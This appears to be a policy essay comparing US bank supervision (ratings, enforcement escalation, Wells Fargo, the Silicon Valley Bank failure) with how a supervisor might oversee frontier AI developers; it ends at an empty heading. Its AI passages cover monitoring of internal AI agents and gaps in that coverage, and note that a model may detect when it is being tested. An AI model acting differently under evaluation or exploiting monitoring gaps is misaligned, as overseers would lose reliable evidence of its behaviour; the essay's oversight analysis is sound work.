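Several outside groups already grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including governance. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the seven companies, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

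SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies manage risk. Anthropic ranked first, with only 35 per cent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The scorecards sometimes rank companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI gave Meta 22 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The two groups measured somewhat different things, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the rotation of bank examiners provides. Still, a company with a poor grade can often point to a better one.

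The larger weakness is that the graders rely mostly on published documents and companies' answers to questionnaires. They could give the imaginary company a good mark for its written policies without learning that its chief executive had overruled the safety staff. A company can also raise its grade by publishing a better policy, even if its staff don't follow it. A low grade has no legal consequences, although it may embarrass the company or worry its customers.

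One advantage of scorecards over evaluators who work by invitation is that a company cannot avoid a grade by declining to take part. A supervisor could use scorecards to decide where to look first.

### Secret or published

Bank supervisors keep individual ratings secret for the same reasons they keep other examination findings secret, above all the risk of a run. Morgan Lewis reports that some commenters on the CAMELS proposal suggested publishing composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. Outsiders could then check whether examiners are too harsh or too lenient, but even 180 days could be too short for a bank still in trouble.

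A bad rating could not start a run on an AI developer. Customers might leave, but that would give managers another reason to improve. Publishing a poor security score could still show attackers which company to target, and examiners might hesitate to give a 4 if they expected a public dispute.

A supervisor could publish the composite and the management score 90 days after telling the company, and withhold the security score until the company had fixed the faults. Readers could still infer a security problem from the composite, so the supervisor would need the power to delay it too. Once several years of ratings were public, independent researchers could test whether developers with poor management scores later had more serious incidents.

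## From a written finding to an enforcement order

A poor rating can cost a bank money and block its plans, but supervisors give their instructions for fixing the problem in separate written findings. If the bank does not comply, the agency can take increasingly severe steps, up to closing the bank. The main statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818, gives the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC enforcement powers over the banks each supervises.

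| Step | Who acts | Public? | Can a court enforce it? | If the bank ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Examiners | No | No | Nothing directly, though the underlying facts can lower a rating |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA), or the Federal Reserve's matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Examiners, in a letter or report to the board | No | No | The agency can take enforcement action |
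| Board resolution or memorandum of understanding | The bank's board, alone or with the agency | Usually not | No | The agency has strong evidence for a formal action |
| Written agreement | The board and the agency | Yes | No | Fines or an order |
| Cease-and-desist or consent order | The agency | Yes | Yes | Fines, a court case or, for a wilful violation, closure |
| Fine | The agency | Yes | Yes | The agency sues to collect |
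| Removal or ban of a manager | The agency | Yes | Yes | Criminal prosecution of the manager |
| Loss of insurance or charter | The FDIC for insurance, the chartering authority for the charter | Yes | Yes | The bank cannot continue as before |

### The private steps

An observation describes a weakness that is not serious enough for a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), requires an observation to state that the bank does not have to act. It also bars examiners from asking for a plan or tracking what the bank does. The OCC had not published the manual before August 2026, so outsiders could not check examiners' work against it (OCC, 2026).

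A matter requiring attention (MRA) requires a bank to correct a problem, so OCC examiners may not use phrases such as "we recommend", which would make the correction sound optional. Examiners describe the concern, its cause, the likely consequences of leaving it alone, what the bank must correct, and what its managers have promised to do, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible. Managers who cannot commit during the examination have 30 days after receiving the letter to do so. Examiners then normally check progress every quarter.

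The Federal Reserve uses Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs) for serious problems that a bank's board needs to address right away. An MRIA is more urgent than a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) but has no more legal force.

If the bank misses its deadline, the agency may ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which lists the corrections the board promises to make. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC sometimes accept a resolution that the board passes by itself. Breaking either promise helps the agency show that private promises have not worked, but it is not in itself grounds for an order under 12 U.S.C. 1818.

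### Orders with legal force

A written agreement is public, and the agency can fine a bank that breaks it, but no court can enforce it. A cease-and-desist order is also public and backed by fines, and a court can enforce it. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), an order can limit a bank's growth or activities, or require it to sell assets, repay customers or hire qualified managers.

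Boards usually agree to these orders, which are then called consent orders and have the same legal force as contested ones. If a board refuses, the agency files charges and an administrative law judge holds a hearing. The head of the agency makes the final decision, which the bank can appeal to a federal court. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

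The statute sets three levels of fine. Before adjustment for inflation, the daily maximum is $5,000 for an ordinary violation and $25,000 for more serious misconduct, such as a reckless practice that causes more than a minimal loss. For knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss, the daily maximum for a bank is $1 million or 1 per cent of its assets, whichever is less.

To remove a manager, the agency must prove misconduct that led to harm or personal gain and that involved either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. It can then ban the manager from the whole industry.

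The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, although existing deposits stay insured for at least six months. The chartering authority can close the bank, and deliberately violating a cease-and-desist order is sufficient grounds.

Agencies can skip steps. The OCC usually gives a bank a chance to fix the problem before each new step, but it moves faster with large or complex banks.

### The 2026 rule

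An agency can issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank has broken a law, a written agreement or a condition the agency imposed in writing, or has engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule to define "unsafe or unsound practice" and to limit matters requiring attention (MRAs). They received 36 comments and issued the final rule in August 2026.

The final definition of an unsafe or unsound practice requires material harm, actual or likely, to the bank's finances or the insurance fund. The rule in the Federal Register defines financial harm as losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are the CAMELS components except management, so bad governance is an unsafe or unsound practice only if it damages, or is likely to damage, one of the other components or the insurance fund.

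The standard for an MRA is lower. Examiners need only show that material harm could reasonably be expected under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or that the bank has broken a banking law. In 2022, for example, they could have treated a large rise in interest rates as foreseeable and issued an MRA to a bank that was vulnerable to one. The agencies argue that this standard would have been enough to address the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

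Unlike the proposal, the final rule does not apply to enforcement against individuals, because one manager's misconduct will rarely threaten the finances of a very large bank, and that manager could move to a smaller bank and do the same there. It also adds guidance on how examiners should adjust for a bank's size and risk. At the largest banks, damage to a single line of business can count as material, while at a small bank examiners look at the whole institution.

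The rule also makes it harder to move from one step to the next. Examiners can't turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it, and failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice. A bank that ignores an MRA about its risk controls may face a memorandum, but to issue a cease-and-desist order the agency still has to prove likely harm or another legal ground. Bankers would reply that an examiner's opinion should not become binding just because the examiner repeated it. That objection is fair for trivial findings, but every MRA must now meet a test of material harm or legal violation, so there is less reason to let a bank ignore one.

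The OCC can also act on poor governance by sending a notice of deficiency to a bank that falls short of the agency's published safety standards, even if the shortfall does not meet the test for an MRA. The bank normally has 30 days to submit a plan. If it fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the OCC must issue an order that a court can enforce.

The OCC expects the rule to produce fewer MRAs and save banks more than $100 million a year. It accepted that supervisors might spot some risks later than before, but thought this unlikely because examiners would concentrate on the most serious ones. It is too early to know whether the OCC is right, since the rule took effect only on 2 November. The number of MRAs will be a poor measure of the rule's success, because it will probably fall whether or not banks become safer.

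Other changes go in the same direction. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported that by March the OCC was already reviewing whether its outstanding MRAs concerned material financial risks. On the day of the final rule, the OCC also proposed standards for which legal violations can support an MRA, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the higher bar, warning that it could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse. The agencies say that a severe cybersecurity weakness can still qualify for an MRA, but an examiner has to connect it to likely financial damage.

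### How long findings stay open

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Bank Supervision* (November 2024) analyses all 6,775 findings that the OCC issued from January 2018 to May 2023, about seven for each bank the OCC supervised.

| Time until the finding closed | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 72% |
| 2 to 3 years | 12% |
| 3 to 4 years | 4% |
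| More than 4 years | 12% |

About one finding in six stayed open for more than three years, roughly the point at which OCC policy favoured stronger action. Many of the oldest concerned commercial lending, governance or computer systems. Some delay is reasonable, since a large bank may need years to replace a computer system. But about 9 per cent of the findings from 2018 were still open in May 2023, and only about half of those were linked to enforcement actions.

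These figures will not be comparable with future ones. In those years the OCC kept a finding open until examiners were satisfied that the correction would last. Since August 2026, examiners have had to close a finding as soon as they confirm that the correction works, so findings will close sooner even if banks correct problems no faster.

GAO's auditors also followed individual cases. At one small bank, examiners criticized weak risk assessments and, about three months later, began a closer examination of its financial technology business. They found two legal violations and required a plan. By the next annual report, the bank had not followed the plan and was still expanding the business aggressively, so the OCC took formal action. The auditors found no case in their OCC sample where a finding met the agency's criteria for escalation but was not escalated.

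The Federal Reserve was slower. It downgraded one large bank in June 2022 but took about ten months to issue even an informal action. It began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. GAO had warned in 2019 that the Federal Reserve relied on staff judgement, without specific and measurable guidelines for escalation. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) recommended clearer procedures. The Federal Reserve agreed but had not made the change by that November.

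### Prompt corrective action

Congress had already tried to limit this kind of delay. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent institutions stay open, which increased the eventual losses. In 1991 Congress introduced prompt corrective action, under which certain restrictions apply automatically as a bank's capital falls. The table shows one of several ratios a bank must meet.

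| Category | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as raising capital or replacing directors |
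| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Receivership or a similar takeover within 90 days, unless the agencies agree on another course |

A supervisor who is reluctant to upset a bank can postpone a memorandum but can't waive the limits on an undercapitalized bank's growth. Supervisors still have some discretion, because someone has to decide how much the bank's loans are worth.

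The bigger weakness is that capital usually falls late in a bank's decline. GAO concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after the financial crisis. It has since asked Congress to consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. A 2010 law also required the Federal Reserve to write rules for earlier intervention by January 2012, but it had not finished them by late 2024. Officials said other rules served much of the same purpose.

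### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo had plenty of capital when its unauthorized-accounts scandal broke, so its capital level did not trigger prompt corrective action. Managers had set branch staff aggressive sales targets, and some staff met them by opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank later counted up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts.

The OCC was slow to respond. Its own review in 2017 found that examiners had learned in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives, but did not follow them up properly. The agency issued five MRAs about sales practices in June 2015. In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million, equal to about three days of the bank's profits that year. The chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned the next month.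 He later accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve issued a consent order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap would remain until the bank improved its governance and controls. Wells Fargo could still make new loans, but once it reached the cap, it could expand one business only by shrinking another. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

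The order called for an outside review of the bank's progress by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025. During those seven years, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to well over $4 trillion.

The cap probably put more pressure on the bank than the fines did, because its cost rose every year and shareholders could see rivals growing. Unlike closing the bank, it also left existing customers' accounts and loans in place. But the bank improved slowly, and one case cannot prove that the cap caused the improvement, since Wells Fargo was also under other orders and brought in a new chief executive in 2019.

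In 2023 the OCC added an appendix on large banks with "persistent weaknesses" to its enforcement manual (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Updated Enforcement Action Policies and Procedures Manual*, 2023). The 2026 edition omits it, but any cease-and-desist order can still restrict a bank's growth.

A scandal like the one at Wells Fargo would be harder to stop early under the new definition of an unsafe practice. The bank initially refunded only about $2.6 million in fees, when it was earning more than $20 billion a year. An agency could still act on the violations of law, but it would struggle to show at the outset that the sales targets were likely to damage the bank's finances.

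### A ladder for AI developers

The powers that Wills proposes for AI supervisors increase roughly in severity, from guidance to required changes to a system, a delayed release and finally loss of the licence. To work as an escalation process, they also need deadlines and reasons for moving to the next step.

Suppose a developer gives its researchers a new model on 11 January and plans to release it on 5 April. AI agents powered by the model run on three groups of computers, but the company's monitoring software covers only two. Examiners begin a review on 25 January and notice the gap within days.

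| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Guidance | The supervisor sends the board a written finding and asks for complete monitoring within three weeks |
| 22 February | Check | A fifth of the agents' work is still unmonitored |
| 24 February | Required changes | A binding order bars the model from any computer without monitoring; the company has ten days to challenge it in court |
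| 10 March | Check | Researchers have moved some agents to a fourth group of computers, also unmonitored |
| 12 March | Delayed release | The supervisor postpones the release until the company has shown 30 days of complete monitoring |
| 30 April | Licence | Examiners find that managers knowingly let the unmonitored work continue, and the supervisor begins proceedings to revoke the licence |

A bank supervisor's normal timetable would be far too slow for overseeing frontier AI developers. The OCC aims to present a proposed order within 180 days of the start of an examination and gives the board 30 days to sign it. If the order does not require a plan, the OCC first checks compliance within another 120 days. If each stage took the full time, the first check would come 330 days after the examination began, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

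The order of 24 February contributes most to safety. Delaying the release puts commercial pressure on the company but does not stop agents already running inside it. Losing the licence might not stop them either, because Wills's licence covers training new models. For revocation to stop them, the statute would also have to cover the use of existing models.

Revoking a licence is so drastic that managers may doubt the supervisor will ever do it. A limit on growth, like the Wells Fargo cap, would be a more believable threat. As a step between the delayed release and the loss of the licence, the supervisor could bar the company from starting a larger training run until its monitoring was complete. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would allow a similar restriction.

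The supervisor also needs a legal basis that does not depend on proving likely harm. On 24 February nobody could show that the unmonitored agents would probably cause a disaster. But if the law required developers to monitor their internal models, examiners would only have to show that the company had not. The OCC's notices of deficiency work in much the same way.

Fast orders can also be wrong. The company could seek a quick remedy by going to court within ten days, as banks can when they receive temporary orders, but the restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

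### Where automatic triggers would help

Automatic triggers would be most useful where a supervisor might be tempted to wait. If a developer missed the deadline for correcting a serious finding, the law could impose a restriction unless a senior official gave written reasons for an extension. If monitoring failed for more than a day, the law could require the affected agents to stop until monitoring was working again. Examiners can check whether these conditions have been met without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

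Triggers based on the level of risk would be much harder to define, because AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio. A dangerous-capability test could produce a number, but the company often runs the test itself, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A limit on the number of reported incidents would penalize companies that look hard for problems.

Even the share of agents' work that a company reports monitoring can be misleading. In the invented case, the company might have reported complete coverage because its list of computers left out the third group. Examiners would have to check the list against independent evidence, such as electricity use or purchase records.

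False alarms would be common at first, so an automatic response should be limited and easy to reverse. Pausing the affected agents for a few days would be reasonable after a monitoring failure. Revoking a licence should always require a decision by an official who has heard the company's side.

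## Silicon Valley Bank: what examiners found and why they did not stop it

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve supervised it jointly with California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, came out seven weeks later and opens with an *Executive Summary*. The Federal Reserve also released 25 documents as *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*, most of them letters and examination reports that would normally have stayed secret. Because the Federal Reserve was judging its own work, it helps that its Office of Inspector General (OIG) also investigated and published a separate account, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*, in September 2023.

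### A large bank with a small bank's examiners

The bank served technology and life sciences start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. When investment boomed in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited the money they raised. The holding company's assets grew by 271 per cent between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the US banking industry grew by 29 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and most of the bank's customers held far more than that. By the end of 2022 about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 per cent at other large banks.

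The bank put more than half of its assets into securities, mainly long-dated, government-backed mortgage bonds. These carried almost no risk of default but a large interest-rate risk. Like the hypothetical bank described earlier, it could keep most of them on its books at cost. Its main capital ratio was 12 per cent, two percentage points above the average for large banks.

The Federal Reserve gives banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets regional supervision, and gives larger banks a dedicated team and stricter rules. Until July 2018 the threshold for closer supervision was $50 billion, and as Silicon Valley Bank approached that size, examiners had begun discussing the change with its managers. After Congress loosened the law that year, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold to $100 billion. This postponed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years, and its managers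 made no plan to prepare for it.

The regional team had a lead examiner and three or four dedicated staff, and borrowed colleagues for particular examinations. Its recommended hours came from a statistical model originally designed for much smaller banks. For 2019, they were 3,920 hours on the bank's lending and 50 on its liquidity. The team spent more time than recommended overall, but its hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets rose from about $70 billion to over $100 billion. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve classed the bank as low risk because its customers were less exposed than hotels and restaurants, and it cancelled five examinations.

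Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which did the day-to-day supervision, asked for 12 more examiners the following March, but the new team was not fully staffed until August 2022. By then Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets. Nobody had prepared earlier for the handover to the new team, partly because senior officials in Washington did not want examiners to apply large-bank standards before the bank formally qualified for them.

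### What examiners found

In March 2019 examiners on the regional team wrote that the bank's funding came mainly from private equity and venture capital firms and could become volatile at short notice. They issued an MRA about how the bank managed this risk, but rated its liquidity 1, the best score, because it had plenty of cash at the time. The rating stayed at 1 until August 2022.

The new team examined liquidity first. Its letter of 2 November 2021 contained six findings, two of them urgent. The bank grouped its depositors too broadly to estimate how fast they might withdraw their money in a crisis. It had not thoroughly tested its emergency sources of cash, and its internal reviewers had not challenged these weaknesses. All of these problems mattered when depositors ran on the bank in March 2023.

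Federal and state examiners then reviewed how the board held managers to account and how good its information was. Their joint letter of 31 May 2022, DFPI's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2022), contained three "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs), the Federal Reserve's term for urgent findings. These concerned the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit. Directors lacked experience of risk management at large financial firms and did not press managers hard enough about the risk reports they received. Executives' pay did not depend on how well they controlled risk. One director told supervisors that year that controls always lag behind growth.

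On 17 August 2022 supervisors lowered the bank's management and composite ratings from 2 to 3 and its liquidity rating from 1 to 2. They also gave the holding company a Deficient-1 rating for governance. These were the first downgrades since at least 2017, and the company lost its "well managed" status.

Examiners kept adding findings until January 2023. The Federal Reserve listed all those still open when the bank failed, which fall into these groups:

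| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Twelve of the 31 were MRIAs. The interest-rate finding was not one of them.

### What they missed

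The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 but mentioned them only as advice, which the bank did not have to follow. They continued to rate its sensitivity to market risk 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

In April 2022 managers responded to the latest breach by changing their model's assumption about how long deposits would stay. This lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds or the deposits. They also removed the hedges, contracts that would have paid out as interest rates rose, because they expected rates to fall again. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning than a bank changing its model because the results were bad.

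The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December. Over the year, the unrecognized loss on the bonds the bank carried at cost grew from about $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of equity.

In their August 2022 ratings letter, examiners treated Silicon Valley Bank's securities as a source of safety. They wrote that 64 per cent of the bank's assets were in cash and fixed-income securities, nearly all of the securities government-backed, and that this offset some of the risk from its rapid growth. They considered the risk of default but overlooked the price the securities would fetch in a sale. On 15 November, after managers disclosed that rising rates would reduce the bank's interest income instead of increasing it as predicted, examiners issued their only interest-rate finding, which concerned the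 reliability of the bank's models. They also planned to lower the market-risk rating to 3, but the bank failed before they did.

Examiners also misjudged the depositors. They knew that the accounts were large and uninsured, but they seem to have assumed, as the managers did, that customers would stay because they were loyal. A standard measure for regional banks counted these accounts as stable funding. At a ratings meeting in January 2023, staff did not propose a lower liquidity rating. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the meeting notes record that the rating could later go up or down, depending on withdrawals.

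Other Federal Reserve staff had seen the danger. In June 2022, analysts in Washington who monitor the whole banking system named the company among those with the largest unrealized losses and put it on a watch list. They warned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money, and the bank failed much as they had described nine months later. The San Francisco examiners had access to the analysts' reports but did not change their priorities.

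### What they saw but did not act on

In February 2021 the regional team told the bank to expect an enforcement action over its technology controls. It then dropped the plan and left the management rating at 2. The Federal Reserve's review reports that staff did not think policymakers would pursue the action. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, however, federal and state officials discussed the matter and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.

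That autumn the new team proposed lower ratings. Officials put off the decision for six months to gather more evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. When they did so, the company could have raised capital or sold bonds on far better terms than it got in 2023. Its share price peaked on 15 November 2021, 13 days after the liquidity letter, and its unrealized losses on bonds were only about $1.6 billion at the end of that year.

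From July 2022, a rule required the company to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own 30-day stress test. It failed the test repeatedly, then adopted milder assumptions. Examiners accepted the managers' description of the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve later concluded that the company had broken the rule and should have received an MRIA (matter requiring immediate attention).

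The August downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would take at least informal enforcement action, and they planned a memorandum of understanding. The San Francisco examiners, supervision staff in Washington, Federal Reserve lawyers and the DFPI all took part in drafting it. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. When the bank failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade, the draft was about to go to the DFPI for another round of comments.

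The draft agreement covered oversight by directors and managers, risk management, technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but not interest-rate risk. If the bank had signed promptly, it might have been better prepared for withdrawals, but the agreement would not necessarily have required it to do anything about its bonds.

By the winter, senior officials must have known about the problem. On 1 December 2022 the examiners sent a memo to their superiors in San Francisco and Washington, warning of heavy losses if the bank had to sell securities to cover withdrawals. Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. On 14 February 2023, 24 days before the failure, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank's unrealized losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital by September 2022.

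Officials in Washington also grade the regional Reserve Banks' supervision. For 2022 they graded San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team's "superior ability". Some of these officials had helped decide the bank's ratings, so they were partly grading their own decisions.

### The withdrawals of March 2023

On 8 March the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. That day Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it was closing. Venture capital investors and start-up founders knew one another and exchanged information online. On 9 March customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. For comparison, Washington Mutual's customers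 withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

The bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it later struggled to move collateral to the right place in time. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. The DFPI closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. The FDIC first estimated the loss to the insurance fund at $20 billion, then lowered its estimate to about $16.1 billion in May.

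The panic spread to Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed on 12 March, and to First Republic in San Francisco, which lasted until 1 May. The FDIC was the main federal supervisor of both. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* gives these figures:

| Bank | Insured share of deposits | Share of deposits withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
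| Silicon Valley Bank | 6% | 25%, with another 62% expected | One day, and the next |
| Signature | 10% | 20%, with another 9% expected | One day, and the next business day |
| First Republic | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

Signature closely resembled Silicon Valley Bank. It had grown fast on large uninsured deposits, and many of its customers came from one industry, cryptocurrency. First Republic was less extreme on both uninsured deposits and interest-rate risk, and Tarullo thinks it might have survived if the other two had not failed first. Its failure is better evidence of the harm done by mistakes elsewhere than of the quality of its own examiners. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 March, the government promised to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans on generous terms.

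### Weaker rules and a culture of consensus

Barr blamed the bank's directors and managers first. He attributed the supervisors' failures to looser rules after 2018 and a change of culture under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. In interviews, staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them, although no written policy required examiners to hold back. Barr concluded that supervisors had been too deliberative and too concerned with reaching consensus.

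The evidence on delay supports him. Officials dropped the technology action, deferred the 2021 downgrade for lack of proof and spent more than half a year on a memorandum that had no legal force. But Quarles's leadership can't be the whole explanation, because officials worked on the memorandum while Barr was in charge of supervision. Either the culture outlasted the people who had encouraged it, or the slowness had older causes.

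The evidence against the looser rules is more mixed. Raising the threshold to $100 billion clearly kept the bank with the regional team for longer. The earlier rules would also have required the bank to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which means holding enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The Federal Reserve estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 per cent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Under those rules, its reported capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower. Such shortfalls would have forced managers to act sooner, but correcting them would not have covered a run on 85 per cent of deposits.

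The old rules would also have required the company to take the Federal Reserve's stress test before 2024. But the 2022 test assumed a recession with low interest rates, so it would not have shown how much rising rates could reduce the value of the bank's bonds.

Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, noted that the Federal Reserve's inspector general did not adopt Barr's view of the culture under Quarles. The inspector general also did not blame the looser rules for less intense supervision, except while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. He put more of the responsibility on the supervisors' own decisions and listed several times when they should have lowered the bank's ratings. GAO's criticism, that the guidelines for escalation were unclear, was narrower than Barr's or the inspector general's.

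Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) noted that the DFPI published its own report on 8 May. In it, the DFPI acknowledged that its risk assessments had not sufficiently allowed for the bank's rapid growth. The second supervisor had not corrected the first one's mistakes, and its involvement added another set of reviewers for the memorandum.

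### Process instead of financial risk

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, argues that examiners were too occupied with process to deal with plain interest-rate and liquidity risk. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had similarly told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that good supervision concentrates on the material risks that might make a bank fail.

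The open findings give this diagnosis considerable support. Thirteen concerned technology and data, while the single finding on interest rates was about the quality of a model. Simple arithmetic was enough to show the danger. By the end of 2022 the bonds that the bank carried at cost had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6 per cent. The bank held nearly $100 billion of these bonds, and a rise of two and a half points would cut their value by about $15 billion, almost all of the bank's equity. The Federal Reserve OIG also found that large-bank examiners tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes, and recommended that they pay more attention to financial indicators.

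Six of the findings were about liquidity, and examiners identified the right weaknesses in their November 2021 letter, 16 months before the run. Better priorities among examiners would not have helped if nobody made the bank act on the findings.

The regional team's record also poses a problem for Bowman's view, because the team made the opposite mistake of giving more weight to the bank's financial results than to its risk management. Good profits and ample cash kept the ratings high while examiners recorded weak controls year after year. Supervisors who count only financial risks that are already visible can repeat this error. The governance findings described a board that did not question its managers, and those managers removed the hedges.

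### Flaws in supervision itself

Tarullo's 2026 paper is more pessimistic, arguing that supervision is prone to occasional serious failures even when officials want it to be tough. The problems at the three banks lasted several years, under presidents of both parties, and the reports on all three describe examiners who were slow to act on what they had found. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong at Silicon Valley Bank.

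One cause he identifies is that supervisors' work is hard to monitor, even for the heads of their own agencies. Agency leaders respond by standardizing it through procedures and reviews, which can discourage examiners from using the judgement that makes supervision worthwhile. Standardization can also burden banks with unnecessary demands while missing what matters. In the case of Silicon Valley Bank, for example, one Reserve Bank employee told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model's recommended hours were "a detrimental handcuff", while others thought that teams could ask for exceptions.

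Another cause is political. In good times hardly anyone campaigns for stricter supervision, because borrowers want credit and insured depositors feel safe. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

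Tarullo is cautious about drawing conclusions from three failures, because supervisors' successes stay hidden and decisions that look foolish afterwards may have seemed reasonable at the time. The official reports also contain little about the arguments among examiners, so we often can't tell whether someone raised the right concern and a superior overruled it.

The studies of thrifts and Reserve Bank districts found that closer supervision reduces risk on average. This is compatible with Tarullo's argument, since supervisors could make most banks a little safer and still miss a serious danger at a bank that complies with the rules. Three of the 30 or so largest US banks failed within two months, which is good evidence that supervisors do miss such dangers. It is weaker evidence that the flaws in supervision are structural, because all three failures followed the same unusually fast rise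 in interest rates.

He thinks modest reforms would help only at the margin and that AI may eventually be the best hope of easing the problems of expertise and monitoring. AI could have connected the analysts' warnings to the San Francisco team's plans, but it would not have made supervisors willing to act on the warnings.

### The speed of the run

Some people doubt that any supervisor could have responded in time to the run in March 2023. Greg Becker, the bank's former chief executive, told the Senate that May that he did not believe any bank could survive a run that fast and that large. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures support his claim about the last two days. No bank keeps enough cash to repay 85 per cent of its deposits in 48 hours, and no supervisor could have fixed Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet in that time.

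The speed of the run does not explain why supervisors did not stop the bank's problems in the previous 16 months. Deposits had been leaving since early 2022, slowly enough for examiners to measure and report. Customers ran because the bank had large losses and almost none of its deposits were insured, and supervisors could have acted on both conditions well before the run.

### What carries over to AI developers

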